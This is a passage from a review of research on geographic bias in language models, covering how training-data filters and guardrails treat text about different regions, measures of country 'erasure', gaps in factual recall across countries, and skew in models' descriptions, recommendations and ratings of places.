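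The comparison figure of 26.2 per cent is also puzzling. The paper describes it as the rate for all regions other than the one in question, so it should change with the region left out. Yet the paper uses the same figure for Central America, Western Europe, Western Asia and Northern Europe. These problems don't eliminate a gap of almost 70 percentage points, but they make its exact size hard to interpret.

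### Many sentences, perhaps from few pages

The regional table does not give sentence counts, but Central America's rates of 0.2 and 0.4 per cent cannot both come from fewer than 445 sentences, so the result is not due to a dozen odd sentences. Eastern Europe's total could be as low as 63, which fits all seven of its percentages. Even for Central America, 445 sentences from one page would be much weaker evidence than 445 from different pages.

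Suppose, for example, that a sample has 450 sentences about Central America. Two pages of an escort directory supply 432 of them, because each page repeats one template 216 times with different names and cities. The other 18 sentences come from 18 ordinary pages. If a filter flags every sentence from the directory and nothing else, it flags 96 per cent of the sentences but only two of the 20 pages.

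The audit reports its flag rates with Wilson confidence intervals, which treat every sentence as an independent observation. In this example the interval would run from 94 to 97 per cent, which looks very precise. A better way to judge the uncertainty is to take many random samples of 20 pages from the 20, allowing repeats within each sample. About 12 per cent of these samples would include neither directory page and so have a flag rate of zero.

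Pages of this kind are common on the web. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found 280 groups in C4 that each contained more than 5,000 near-identical documents, including one group of 250,933. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes templated documents and filler text for search engines that recur across websites. Developers often remove such text before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, removes both duplicate documents and repeated passages within documents. The audit does not describe any such step.

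Stranisci and colleagues resampled whole documents when they measured agreement between the systems, but they do not mention doing so for the regional rates. They also do not name the test behind their regional p-values, one of which is strangely weak. MD-Judge flagged 65.9 per cent of the Central American sentences, far more than in most other regions, but the paper gives the adjusted p-value only as below 0.05. If the 445 sentences were independent, it would be far below 0.001. The test may have accounted for sentences coming from the same page, in which case the weak result would suggest that few pages lie behind the Central American figures.

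### Why the flagged text looks like sexual advertising

The paper includes no example sentences from Central America, so their content has to be inferred. They are most likely sexual advertising or pornography. The C4 list, which looks for sexual words, matched nearly all of them, as did two guardrails with categories for sexual content, while the filters built for slurs, hate and general toxicity flagged very few. A politely worded escort advertisement would produce this pattern, but a news report about gang violence probably would not.

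Such advertisements do occur in the wider sample. The sentences that the researchers had people label by hand include one promoting call girls in Hyderabad and another about webcam performers. Similarly, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that pornographic actors were the occupation filters removed most often among Western women. The linking of names to Wikidata might also have contributed. If the program matched a first name common in escort advertisements to a singer born in Honduras, it would count each of those advertisements as a mention of Central America.

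Sexual vocabulary also seems to explain much of the rest of the table. The ten regions rank in almost the same order by C4 list rate as by Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard rate, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in both cases (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation for MD-Judge is weaker, at 0.55. The guardrails may therefore be reacting mostly to what the sampled sentences are about, and only a little to the region.

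The audit compares sentences about different regions without holding their content constant. Replacing "Honduran" with "Danish" in the same sentence and checking whether the verdict changes would test whether "Honduran" itself raises the risk of a flag. A tally of the harm categories that the guardrails gave for the Central American sentences would also show how many of the flags concern sex. The paper reports such a tally only for the sentences that no filter had flagged. For those sentences, Llama Guard's most frequent categories were intellectual property and privacy, and only Qwen3Guard had sexual content among its top three.

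Even if the sexual explanation is right, guardrails may still treat harmless text unfairly. Sabadin and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, the size used in the audit. It flagged 26.2 per cent of their harmless English sentences as unsafe, not counting any it labelled "controversial". They chose these sentences to be difficult, so the rate for ordinary text should be much lower. Their study compares languages, so it cannot show whether naming a particular country makes a wrong flag more likely.

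### No simple divide between rich and poor regions

Outside Central America, the results do not support the idea that Western systems suppress text about poorer countries. Llama Guard flagged text about Western Asia, which includes Syria and Yemen as well as Israel and the Gulf states, almost as rarely as text about Western Europe. All three guardrails flagged text about Southern Asia less often than text about Northern America, and Qwen3Guard flagged it less often than text about any other region in the table.

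Every guardrail flagged a high share of sentences about Eastern Asia, which includes Japan, South Korea and China. Stranisci and colleagues had not expected this from Qwen3Guard, a Chinese model, which flagged 82.7 per cent of them. They argue that the guardrails' similar treatment of regions reflects homogenisation more than where each developer is based. But the C4 list, which can reflect a developer's cultural outlook only through its choice of words, flagged almost the same share, 82.2 per cent. A large amount of sexual text in the Eastern Asian sample would explain both figures without homogenisation.

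The Hatebase list reverses the usual pattern. It flagged about 15 per cent of the sentences about Western Europe and Western Asia, twice its average of 7.5 per cent elsewhere. The paper's explanation is that the list's slurs are skewed towards text about non-Western groups, but this would predict a low rate for Western Europe. The sampling method is a likelier cause. If the sample includes only flagged sentences, and few sentences about Western Europe contain sexual words, then a larger share of those included must have been flagged by another filter.

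"Married to" was one of the phrases that the Hatebase list matched most often in Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment. A sentence about a woman married to a French count would enter the sample this way, and a guardrail would correctly classify it as safe. Some of the apparent leniency towards Western Europe may therefore come from harmless sentences that the filter matched by mistake.

### What two readers would have kept

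Two linguistics students, a man and a woman interning with the research team, also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They noted what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. Overall, they would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text flagged by filters and 91.3 per cent of the text flagged by guardrails.

Their reasons show that many flags were unhelpful. For 76 sentences, they said removal would lose practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. For another 54, they wanted to preserve a political viewpoint. They were more divided over sex work. They marked 41 sentences for removal for treating sex workers as commodities, but wanted to keep 22 others, including the Hyderabad advertisement, because removal would make sex workers less visible.

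The two percentages are less reliable than they look because the researchers deliberately chose extra sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. Text that both kinds of system flag is probably worse on average, so a sample with too little of it overstates how often the systems are wrong. The paper mentions no correction for this.

The students also disagreed with each other in 15 per cent of cases. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. If both were equally willing to remove text, both would have removed about 9 per cent of the 500 sentences, and at least one would have removed about 24 per cent. The share that "annotators would keep" could be around 91 or around 76 per cent, depending on how disagreements were counted, which the paper does not state.

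Either way, the students would have kept most of the flagged text, and a different counting rule would probably not change that. But two students from one research team cannot represent how people in different countries judge harm, as the authors acknowledge. The paper also does not break down the students' decisions by region, so they may have kept nearly all the flagged Central American sentences or thrown most of them out as advertisements.

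### From flagged sentences to the portrayal of places

Stranisci and colleagues suggest that flagging Central American content before training "could lead to geographical biases observed in language generation" and to cultural homogenisation, citing studies by Schwöbel and colleagues and by Qadri and colleagues. Both cited studies examined the output of finished models, and neither compared models trained with and without a filter, so the suggestion remains untested.

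The hypothesis depends on three conditions. A filter would have to remove a substantial share of the web's text about Central America, which the audit cannot establish from a sample of mostly flagged sentences. The removed text would have to contain facts or perspectives that the remaining text lacks. The effect of losing it would then have to last through the rest of training and appear in the model's answers.

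If most of the flagged sentences are escort advertisements, a model trained without them would lose very little knowledge of Honduras. Its portrayal of Honduran women might even become less stereotyped, because it would learn a weaker association between them and sex work. Stranisci and colleagues warn that sexualised advertisements left in training data could strengthen such associations. For this kind of text, filtering could therefore have the opposite effect to the one the hypothesis predicts.

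One version of the hypothesis avoids this objection. The C4 list removes whole pages, so a long report on sexual violence during Guatemala's civil war could disappear along with the advertisements. A model would lose something valuable with each such page. The audit's sentence rates don't show how many such pages there are.

The paper also argues that guardrails suppress the same mentions again when people use the finished system. Llama Guard's 95.9 per cent applies only to a particular collection of web sentences, and text from an escort directory, for example, has little in common with a chatbot's answer about Honduran coffee farming. The figure does not show whether deployed chatbots refuse requests about some countries more than others, which researchers can test by sending them such requests.

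Researchers could check the first part of the hypothesis without training a model. They could take every page that mentions Central America from an unfiltered crawl, apply the C4 list, and count how many distinct pages it removes. People who know the region could then read a random sample of the removed pages and judge how many contained something a model should have learned.

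## From country mentions in training text to model probabilities

If a filter removes many pages about Honduras, the model trains on fewer sentences in which "Honduras" is the next word. As a result, it will probably give that word a lower probability.

For every word in the training text, the training program computes a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. It then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Suppose "I live in" occurs ten times in a corpus, nine times before "Canada" and once before "Pakistan". If the model gives Canada a probability of q and Pakistan the remaining 1 − q, the total penalty is

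−9 · log(q) − log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q is 0.9, which is Canada's share of the ten sentences. The countries' populations make no difference.

Real models copy less exactly because they also learn from similar sentences. For example, "She moved to Pakistan" can raise the probability of "I live in Pakistan". But a country name that is rare throughout the corpus tends to have a low probability in most sentences.

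### How to measure erasure

Schwöbel and colleagues gave each model the words "I live in" and computed the probability that each of 127 countries would follow. They added up the probabilities of alternative names, such as "UK" and "United Kingdom", and scaled the results so that the 127 probabilities summed to 1. They compared these with each country's share of all English speakers, taken from a list on Wikipedia.

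The researchers used 955 wordings because a single one might give odd results. They had ChatGPT rephrase "I am from" and kept 16 versions, such as "I grew up in" and "My home country is". They then varied the subject, for example to "she" or "our cousin". They averaged over all the wordings to get the final country probabilities, in most cases giving more weight to wordings to which the model assigned higher probabilities.

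A country belongs to the erasure set if its reference share is more than r times its probability under the model. Schwöbel and colleagues set r to 3. Their overall score is

ER = Σ p_true · log(p_true / p_model)

where the sum covers only the countries in the erasure set. Here is an invented case with three countries:

| Country | Reference share | Model probability | Ratio | Contribution to ER |
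| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | none |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | none |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 · ln 4 ≈ 0.28 |

Only country C passes the threshold, so ER is 0.28. Small countries can also count as erased because the formula uses ratios, but each country's contribution to ER is proportional to its reference share. If both of C's figures were ten times smaller, it would contribute only 0.028.

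Because of the threshold, a small change in probability can change the score sharply. If the model gave C a probability of 0.07 instead of 0.05, the ratio would be 2.9 and ER would drop from 0.28 to zero. Schwöbel and colleagues chose 3, which has no special meaning for fairness, because it is the whole number at which ER comes closest to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This standard measure of how much two distributions differ applies the same formula to all countries. Schwöbel and colleagues mention that an American guideline on discrimination in hiring would imply a threshold of 1.25. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), which applies the idea to the captions in image datasets, uses 1.5 to catch smaller gaps. Counts of "erased" countries are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same threshold.

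### Ten models and one training corpus

The study tested ten models with 117 million to 20 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, three of GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, and two sizes of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's first LLaMA. All are very old by late-2026 standards, and none had the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

Eswatini, Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda and Madagascar were in the erasure set of all ten models. Another 17 countries were in the set of at least one model, and 105 were in none. Some erasure occurred with every wording, though the amount varied. Model size made little difference.

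GPT-NeoX was trained on the Pile, a public corpus, so Schwöbel and colleagues could count how often each country's name appeared in its training text. ER was 0.46 for both the model and the Pile's counts when measured against the English-speaking population. The model's ER was only 0.08 when the researchers used the Pile's counts as the reference, so its probabilities were much closer to the mentions in its training text than to the population figures.

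This may also explain why model size mattered so little. Even a small model can learn which country names are common, and Schwöbel and colleagues suggest that their small models already had.

### Why the match does not prove the cause

Schwöbel and colleagues say they found a strong correlation but did not establish a cause. They compared existing models with existing text and did not vary the number of mentions to see whether the probabilities changed. Countries with few mentions also tend to differ from others in wealth, in the kinds of text that mention them and in how the model splits their names into tokens.

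Total mentions are also only a rough measure of how often a country follows a phrase such as "I live in". A war can add many sentences about Iraq to a corpus, but hardly any of them begin that way. A proper test would train two models on copies of the same corpus, one of which had, say, half of the sentences that mention Pakistan removed. Given how pretraining works, the probability of "Pakistan" would very likely be lower in the model trained on that copy, but how much lower is much less certain.

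If probabilities followed mentions exactly, a pretraining filter could move a country from parity into the erasure set only by keeping its mentions at less than a third of the rate for other countries. C4's word list removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. If a filter treated countries that unequally, it would keep mentions of the favoured countries at only about 1.6 times the rate for the disfavoured one. One such filter could hardly erase a well-represented country, but it could push a country whose ratio was already 2 over the threshold of 3.

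The choice of reference also matters, because the count of English speakers includes people of very different ability. GPT-2 gave Canada nine times the probability it gave Pakistan, though Canada has about a quarter as many English speakers, so Canada received roughly 35 times as much probability per speaker. Even if only one in ten of Pakistan's English speakers counted, Canada would still receive about 3.5 times as much per speaker.

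### Names in pieces and words at random

Models process text as tokens, and a rare name often consists of several. The models in the study split "Uganda" into "U", "g" and "anda". The probability of the whole name is then a product:

P("U") · P("g" after "U") · P("anda" after "Ug")

Schwöbel and colleagues note that names with several tokens tend to receive lower probabilities. An ideal model would avoid this by giving the first token the combined probability of all the words that begin with it. In real models, small errors can compound because the token probabilities are multiplied, so three that are each 20 per cent too low will roughly halve the result. Schwöbel and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found that this mostly affects countries with a low gross domestic product (GDP). Tokenisers keep common strings whole, so a rarely mentioned country is more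 likely to have its name split, which makes it hard to separate the effect of splitting from that of rarity.

ER measures probabilities rather than finished text, and the way a system chooses words can increase erasure further. In the invented case above, the model gives country C a probability of 5 per cent. Many systems use top-p sampling, which considers only the most probable words that together reach a set total. If that total is 90 per cent, countries A and B already reach it, and the system never names C. Another common setting, the temperature, makes probable words even more probable when it is below 1. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and then rescales them, which reduces C's chance from 5 per cent to less than half a per cent. Schwöbel and colleagues did not measure generated text, but they regard ER as a lower limit on the erasure users would see because the choice of words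 can add to it.

### Place names inside the model

In *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) looked for other signs that models have learned little about a region. They tested older models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word, and generative models such as Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Two of their four indicators involve embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words.

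| Indicator | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- |
| Coverage | How many cities with over 100,000 people have a name that is a single token in the model's vocabulary |
| Knowledge | How often the model names the right country for a capital or large city |
| Distance | Whether cities that are close on the map also have similar embeddings |
| Distortion | Whether a country's main cities are further from other cities in the embeddings than their position on the map would suggest |

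The coverage indicator works for BERT, whose vocabulary contains the names of 34 per cent of the large cities in North America, 23 per cent of those in Europe and 5 per cent of those in Africa. It fails for generative models, as Decoupes and colleagues acknowledge, because these models' vocabularies contain hardly any city names, and those they do contain are mostly spelled like ordinary words, such as Bath.

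The paper concludes that models do worst on Africa on the knowledge indicator. This is true of BERT, which named the right country for 37 per cent of large European cities and 19 per cent of African ones. GPT-3.5 did better on Africa (81 per cent) than on Europe (71 per cent), and of the five generative models, only Llama 2 had its lowest score in Africa. Shared city names distort the comparison, especially for North America, because a model may place a North American city called Athens or Rome in Europe.

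The correlation between distance on the map and distance in the embeddings was weak everywhere. In Llama 3, map distance explained 8 per cent of the variation in embedding distance between cities in Africa, 18 per cent in Europe and 27 per cent in Asia.

To measure distortion, the researchers added 1 to the average distance in the embeddings and divided the result by 1 plus the average distance on the map. They found Oceania unusually close to the rest of the world and Africa and Eastern Europe unusually far away. However, the continents came out in the same order for all eight models in this test, and Europe's score was always 1.23 to 1.28 times Oceania's. This suggests that the scores mainly reflect distances on the map. Oceania is remote, so the formula divides its embedding distance by a large number whatever the model has learned.

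### Facts about countries

A model can give a country's name a suitable probability and still recall few facts about the country. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) tested whether 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, could recall World Bank statistics. They asked each model 2,225 questions on 11 topics, such as population, unemployment and carbon emissions. They measured error as the difference between the answer and the true value, divided by the larger of the two.

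The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. All 20 models had gaps of at least 0.1 between their best and worst regions.

Some of this may come from the questions. Nearly everyone in rich countries has electricity, so a model that always answers "100 per cent" will do well there without using any information about a particular country. Small mistakes also produce large relative errors when the true value is very small. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the relative error is 0.5, but answering 15 instead of 14 gives a relative error of only 0.07.

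Moayeri and colleagues suspect that training data play a large role in the models' errors, but they do not establish the cause. The models' error for a country had little relation to its population or total GDP. The World Bank publishes the figures for all countries, and they were probably in many models' training data, so a fact's presence there does not seem to be enough for a model to recall it accurately.

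In *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, Stillman and Kruspe (2025) picked 20 random points in each of 177 countries and asked four open models which country the coordinates belonged to. All four scored lower on Africa than on any other inhabited continent. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was right for an average of 13.3 of the 20 points in European countries and 3.3 in African ones, even though many European countries are small and therefore harder to identify from coordinates. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did worse overall, which might be partly because the researchers had compressed it to save memory. How often it named a country was also more closely related to the country's population and GDP, which suggests that it was guessing prominent countries.

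For most kinds of recall, though, size helps. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. These two quantities explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while ten times as many works on the topic raised it by about 0.08. By this rough estimate, a topic with a thousandth of the literature needs a model about ten times as large to reach the same quality.

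The topics were not countries, and S measures published research, which is only a stand-in for training text. But the result is consistent with the small effect of model size on ER. A small model can learn that "Canada" is a more common word than "Uganda", but remembering a particular fact about Uganda from a few pages takes more capacity.

### Do the gaps persist in newer models?

Researchers cannot easily repeat the ER measurement on today's chatbots because it requires the probability of every country's name. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues note in *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) that several commercial models do not provide these probabilities.

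The nearest substitute is the test by Mor-Lan and colleagues, in which 32 models answered questions that did not specify a country. Compared with equal treatment of countries that share a language, the answers under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador in Spanish, and Haiti, Congo and Mali in French. In English, the under-represented countries included Australia and New Zealand, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. In the other languages, about half of the responses contained the American answer, although it would fit only 26 per cent of the time by coincidence. The models most often added it to a correct local answer, and replaced the local answer completely in 6.5 per cent of responses. The test includes only countries with at least a million native speakers of the language, so it reveals little about places such as Uganda, where most English speakers learned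 it as a second language.

Recent tests of factual knowledge still find large gaps between countries. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 100 questions about official statistics, using the same questions for Nigeria, Britain and the United States. In English, the average score was 20 per cent for Nigeria, 49 per cent for Britain and 50 per cent for the United States. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66 and 79 per cent on the two Western countries but only 28 or 29 per cent on Nigeria.

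Asking in a Nigerian language lowered the scores further, by 9 points for Yorùbá on the Nigerian questions. Scores barely improved when the models could answer these questions in English, so the models seem mostly to have lacked the facts rather than the ability to express them.

Afolabi and colleagues argue that online prominence cannot explain the gap, because models did equally well on Britain and the United States even though the United States has a far greater online presence. But both countries have abundant coverage, so comparing them cannot show what happens when coverage is scarce. In addition, 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions draw on a single 2024 health survey, and the models got only 8.6 per cent of these right. The researchers doubt that the survey was too recent for the models, because scores on the 2006 census were just as low, but only three questions drew on that census.

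Afolabi and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 96 per cent of questions about culture and 98 per cent about politics, but only 26 per cent about statistics. How often a country's name appears in training text cannot explain this difference, since all three sets of questions concern the same countries. The researchers suspect that the statistics are mostly in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mainly from prose. If so, adding more ordinary web pages about Chad would do little to improve a model's knowledge of Chad's birth rate.

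Other recent tests also find that models do poorly on Africa, but they disagree on whether there is a general divide between rich and poor regions. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can give complete lists of facts, scores were lowest for Africa and Asia in every model family, but South America was among the best regions. The test is a weak basis for comparing continents, because 78 per cent of its questions are about North America. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that every model tested checked statements from the global North more accurately than those from the global South. The statements differed between regions, so some of that gap may be due to differences in how hard they were to check.

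Romanou and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model's accuracy on a fact depends on where the fact is written down. They collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, mostly from local exams, and separated widely documented facts about a region from facts found mainly in local sources, such as the names of folk instruments. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 84 per cent on the widely documented facts and 69 per cent on the local ones. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into the two groups and agreed with human annotators 76 per cent of the time, so the boundary between the groups is blurred.

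All four models did better on the local facts in the original language than in English translation. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 72.5 per cent in the original languages and 63.4 per cent in English. Poor translations may explain part of the difference. But if models learn such facts mainly from text in local languages, even a filter that keeps every English page about a region could remove much of what a model would have learned about it.

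## How models describe, rate and recommend places

A model that has learned few facts about a country can still write fluent paragraphs about it, rate it out of ten or leave it off a list of holiday destinations. Users read these outputs but never see the word probabilities that researchers use to measure geographical erasure. A story or a travel tip has no correct answer to check it against, so researchers count themes, place names, ratings or choices instead.

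### Descriptions and stories

Qadri and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model from 2022, describe 50 large cities around the world. They used five prompts per city and collected ten answers to each, for a total of 2,500 descriptions. Three annotators in India read each description and marked its themes, such as culture, history, economy or social issues. A theme counted if at least two of them marked it.

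Descriptions of European and North American cities dealt with culture most often. Nine of the ten cities with the lowest culture scores were in Africa or Asia, and so were seven of the ten with the highest economy scores. Almost half of the 50 cities are in Africa or Asia, so chance would put about five of them in each list. The culture result is therefore much stronger evidence of a regional difference than the economy result.

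For African cities, 21 per cent of the descriptions covered culture. This is low, because one of the five prompts asked specifically about the city's culture. A model that always covered culture in response to that prompt, and never in response to the others, would have scored 20 per cent. One of PaLM's descriptions of Mogadishu named it as the capital of Somalia and then immediately discussed the civil war.

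That description could be entirely accurate and still count as simplification. Qadri and colleagues borrow the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's phrase "single story" for a one-sided account that crowds out all others. Their evidence comes from one old model, PaLM, and they warn that the annotators may not have known enough about such different places to judge the texts well. They also ran PaLM with instructions meant to reduce stereotypes, so its descriptions might have been worse without those instructions.

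Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) ran a larger study, *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, which sampled up to 25 cities, towns and villages from each of 190 countries. They requested about 200,000 stories and 100,000 pieces of travel advice from five models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and two models from the French company Mistral. A typical request was for a story about a family from a named town.

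Hardship appeared in 47 per cent of the stories set in Sub-Saharan Africa and 20 per cent of those set in North America. About 99 per cent of all stories expressed some joy, so nearly all the stories of hardship did too. GPT-4 labelled the stories with their locations visible, so it might have applied the hardship label more readily to a story set in Niger than to one set in Canada.

Families in Niger face more hardship than families in Canada, so some difference is realistic. The study has no baseline, so it cannot show how much difference would be excessive. Fiction by writers from each country could serve as a baseline, although published novels also follow literary trends.

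Bhagat and colleagues also scored how distinctive the answers about each place were, by averaging how rare the words were in answers about other places. "Dosa", for example, raises India's score because it seldom appears elsewhere. In travel advice, the scores for Sub-Saharan Africa were 37 to 43 per cent lower than those for North America, depending on the model. The score does not reflect accuracy, so an invented dish would raise it as much as a real one.

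They compared these results with each country's GDP per person and with how often the Pile corpus mentions the country. The table gives the range of correlations across the five models.

| Feature of the output | Correlation with GDP per person | Correlation with mentions in the Pile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinctive words in travel advice | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.45 to 0.53 |
| Distinctive words in stories | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
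| Number of place names in stories | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Share of stories with hardship | −0.54 to −0.38 | −0.20 to −0.13 |

The distinctiveness of stories about a country is more closely related to how much text mentions the country, and the hardship in them to how rich it is. If these correlations reflect causes, a filter that removed many pages about Honduras would be more likely to make stories about the country generic than sad. It is far from certain that they do, because the Pile is only a stand-in for what these models trained on, and often-mentioned countries differ from others in many ways.

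The larger Llama and Mistral models showed much the same disparities as the smaller ones. In travel advice, vocabulary within an answer was slightly more varied for poorer countries in all five models, although the correlation was weak and, for one model, not statistically significant.

### Where to go

Qadri and colleagues tested which regions a model leaves out, using requests such as "I like museums. Which city should I visit?" They combined seven interests with four kinds of application, including an educational tutor, and collected ten answers from Google's PaLM 2 for each combination. Eight of the 22 sub-regions never appeared in the 280 answers: Central, Eastern and Western Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Melanesia, Micronesia and Polynesia. Southern Europe appeared in 49 per cent of the answers and Western Europe in 41 per cent.

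Four of the missing regions consist mostly of small islands, so their absence from museum recommendations is unsurprising. The absence of Eastern and Western Africa is more notable, because more than 800 million people live there. Still, even if all 280 answers were independent, finding no mentions would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent.

Within regions, the answers often named the same city. London made up all of Northern Europe's mentions and Paris 94 per cent of Western Europe's. European cities came up for nearly every interest a user stated, but Southern Asia appeared mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey. Varanasi, a Hindu pilgrimage city, made up 68 per cent of Southern Asia's mentions.

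Qadri and colleagues argue that most travel demand is local, so recommendations that suit an American tourist may be useless to somebody in Nairobi looking for a weekend trip. This is a better argument than their point that London has less than a tenth of Northern Europe's population, because population is a poor guide to where a museum lover should go.

Much newer models also leave most places out, at least when they recommend restaurants. For *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) sent five models nearly a million queries about 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities. They gave the models 320 invented user profiles that varied in age, income, sex and whether the user was a local or a tourist. On average, 31 per cent of the recommended restaurants matched no real local restaurant, and the models never mentioned 94 per cent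 of the real ones.

The share of unmatched restaurants was lower with newer models, falling from 35 per cent with GPT-4o-mini to 24 per cent with GPT-6 Luna, and from 32 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 24 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both newer models still left out more than 90 per cent of the real restaurants. Web search made GPT-6 Luna significantly more accurate in only two of the five cities, and in three the model left out even more real restaurants.

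The researchers then gave each model a list of 100 real restaurants per neighbourhood and told it to choose ten. The models then invented almost no restaurants, but on average a model still never chose 41.5 per cent of the list for any of the 320 users. Nearly a fifth of the restaurants were never chosen by any of the five models. If the models had left out restaurants independently of one another, that share would have been about 1 per cent.

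Every name was on the list, so missing knowledge cannot explain these omissions. They may be partly justified, however, since a good human guide would also leave out bad restaurants. The models left out more restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer online reviews, even when choosing from the list. Income had no significant relationship with the share left out, though the models invented slightly more restaurants in higher-income neighbourhoods.

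### When any country would do

Travel requests contain a preference, but researchers have also asked models to name a country without giving any reason to prefer one. The country a model repeatedly names is its default. The review by Liu, Janowicz and colleagues treats such defaults as a separate kind of geographic bias.

In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the prompt "Name a country, please" 200 times, and 168 of the answers were Japan. When they changed the wording to "Please name a country", the most common answer was Canada, with 104 of 200. With GPT-4.1, 190 of 200 answers were Brazil.

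Liu, Janowicz and colleagues describe a measure of diversity from ecology that makes such results easier to compare. One version is

D = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of answers that name country i. If a model named ten countries equally often, D would be 10. With the first wording, GPT-5.1 seems to have named only Japan and Canada, so the shares are 0.84 and 0.16 and D is about 1.4. With the second wording they are 0.52 and 0.48, and D is 2.0. By this measure, moving one word increased the variety by almost half, but even the better result is tiny compared with the nearly 200 countries available.

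A higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, usually increases diversity. But with GPT-5.1, a third country, Brazil, appeared only when the researchers raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, and then only occasionally.

Models also have default examples for narrower categories of place. Janowicz and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 11 language models in which all consistently gave San Diego Zoo as their example of a zoo, ten gave the Everglades as a wetland and eight mostly gave Paris as a city. Overall, the examples were skewed towards the United States and the West. GPT-3.5 seemed to give more varied answers than newer models, so defaults may be getting stronger.

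Janowicz and colleagues doubt that how often places appear in training text fully explains which ones models name, because the preferred country changes with trivial rewording of the prompt and from one GPT model to the next. They suggest that preference training, or developers' efforts to reduce invented answers, may strengthen defaults, but they did not test this.

Generated images show a similar narrowing, even apart from the stereotypes that services can add by rewriting a prompt. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) found that images of Vienna mostly showed a few famous landmarks, and that newer models such as GPT Image 1.5 did not necessarily produce more varied images.

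### Marks out of ten

Ratings show directly which places a model favours. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi and colleagues gave five models the coordinates, address and nearby places for each of 2,000 locations around the world. They asked each model to rate each location from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to all other inhabited places. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, all from 2023 or early 2024.

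On measurable topics, the ratings were often accurate. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings for infant mortality had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the real figures. But most of the models also rated residents of poorer places as less attractive, moral and intelligent. Gemini Pro's morality ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with infant survival, which the researchers used as a proxy for living conditions.

The control prompts covered quantities that should hardly vary between places, such as residents' average body temperature. The models showed little agreement on these, so their agreement about morality was not just a product of the prompt.

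To compare models, the researchers combined three numbers in a bias score:

bias score = ρ · MAD · a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival. MAD, the mean absolute deviation, is the average distance of the ratings from their mean. The answer rate, a, is the share of requests the model answered, and squaring it rewards models that refuse. In the table's invented example, three models rate the morality of residents in five places, listed from lowest to highest infant survival.

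| Model | Ratings | ρ | MAD | a | Bias score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| C | Same as A, but refuses half of the requests | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Gemini Pro behaved like model A. Its morality ratings had a MAD of 1.23, which gives a score of 0.63 · 1.23 ≈ 0.77, the highest in the study. Averaged over five sensitive topics, scores ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 to 0.54 for Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 Turbo at 0.10.

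GPT-4 Turbo was closer to model B. Its bias score for intelligence was only 0.01, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with infant survival. The correlation rose to 0.59 when the researchers calculated an average rating from the probabilities of the possible digits, which reveals much smaller differences. A model can therefore have a low bias score and still rank places in a familiar order, with very small differences between their ratings.

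The correlation with infant survival does not show that the models respond to poverty itself. Many places with low infant survival are in Africa and South Asia, so a model that simply rated those regions low would produce a similar result.

### Twenty million forced choices

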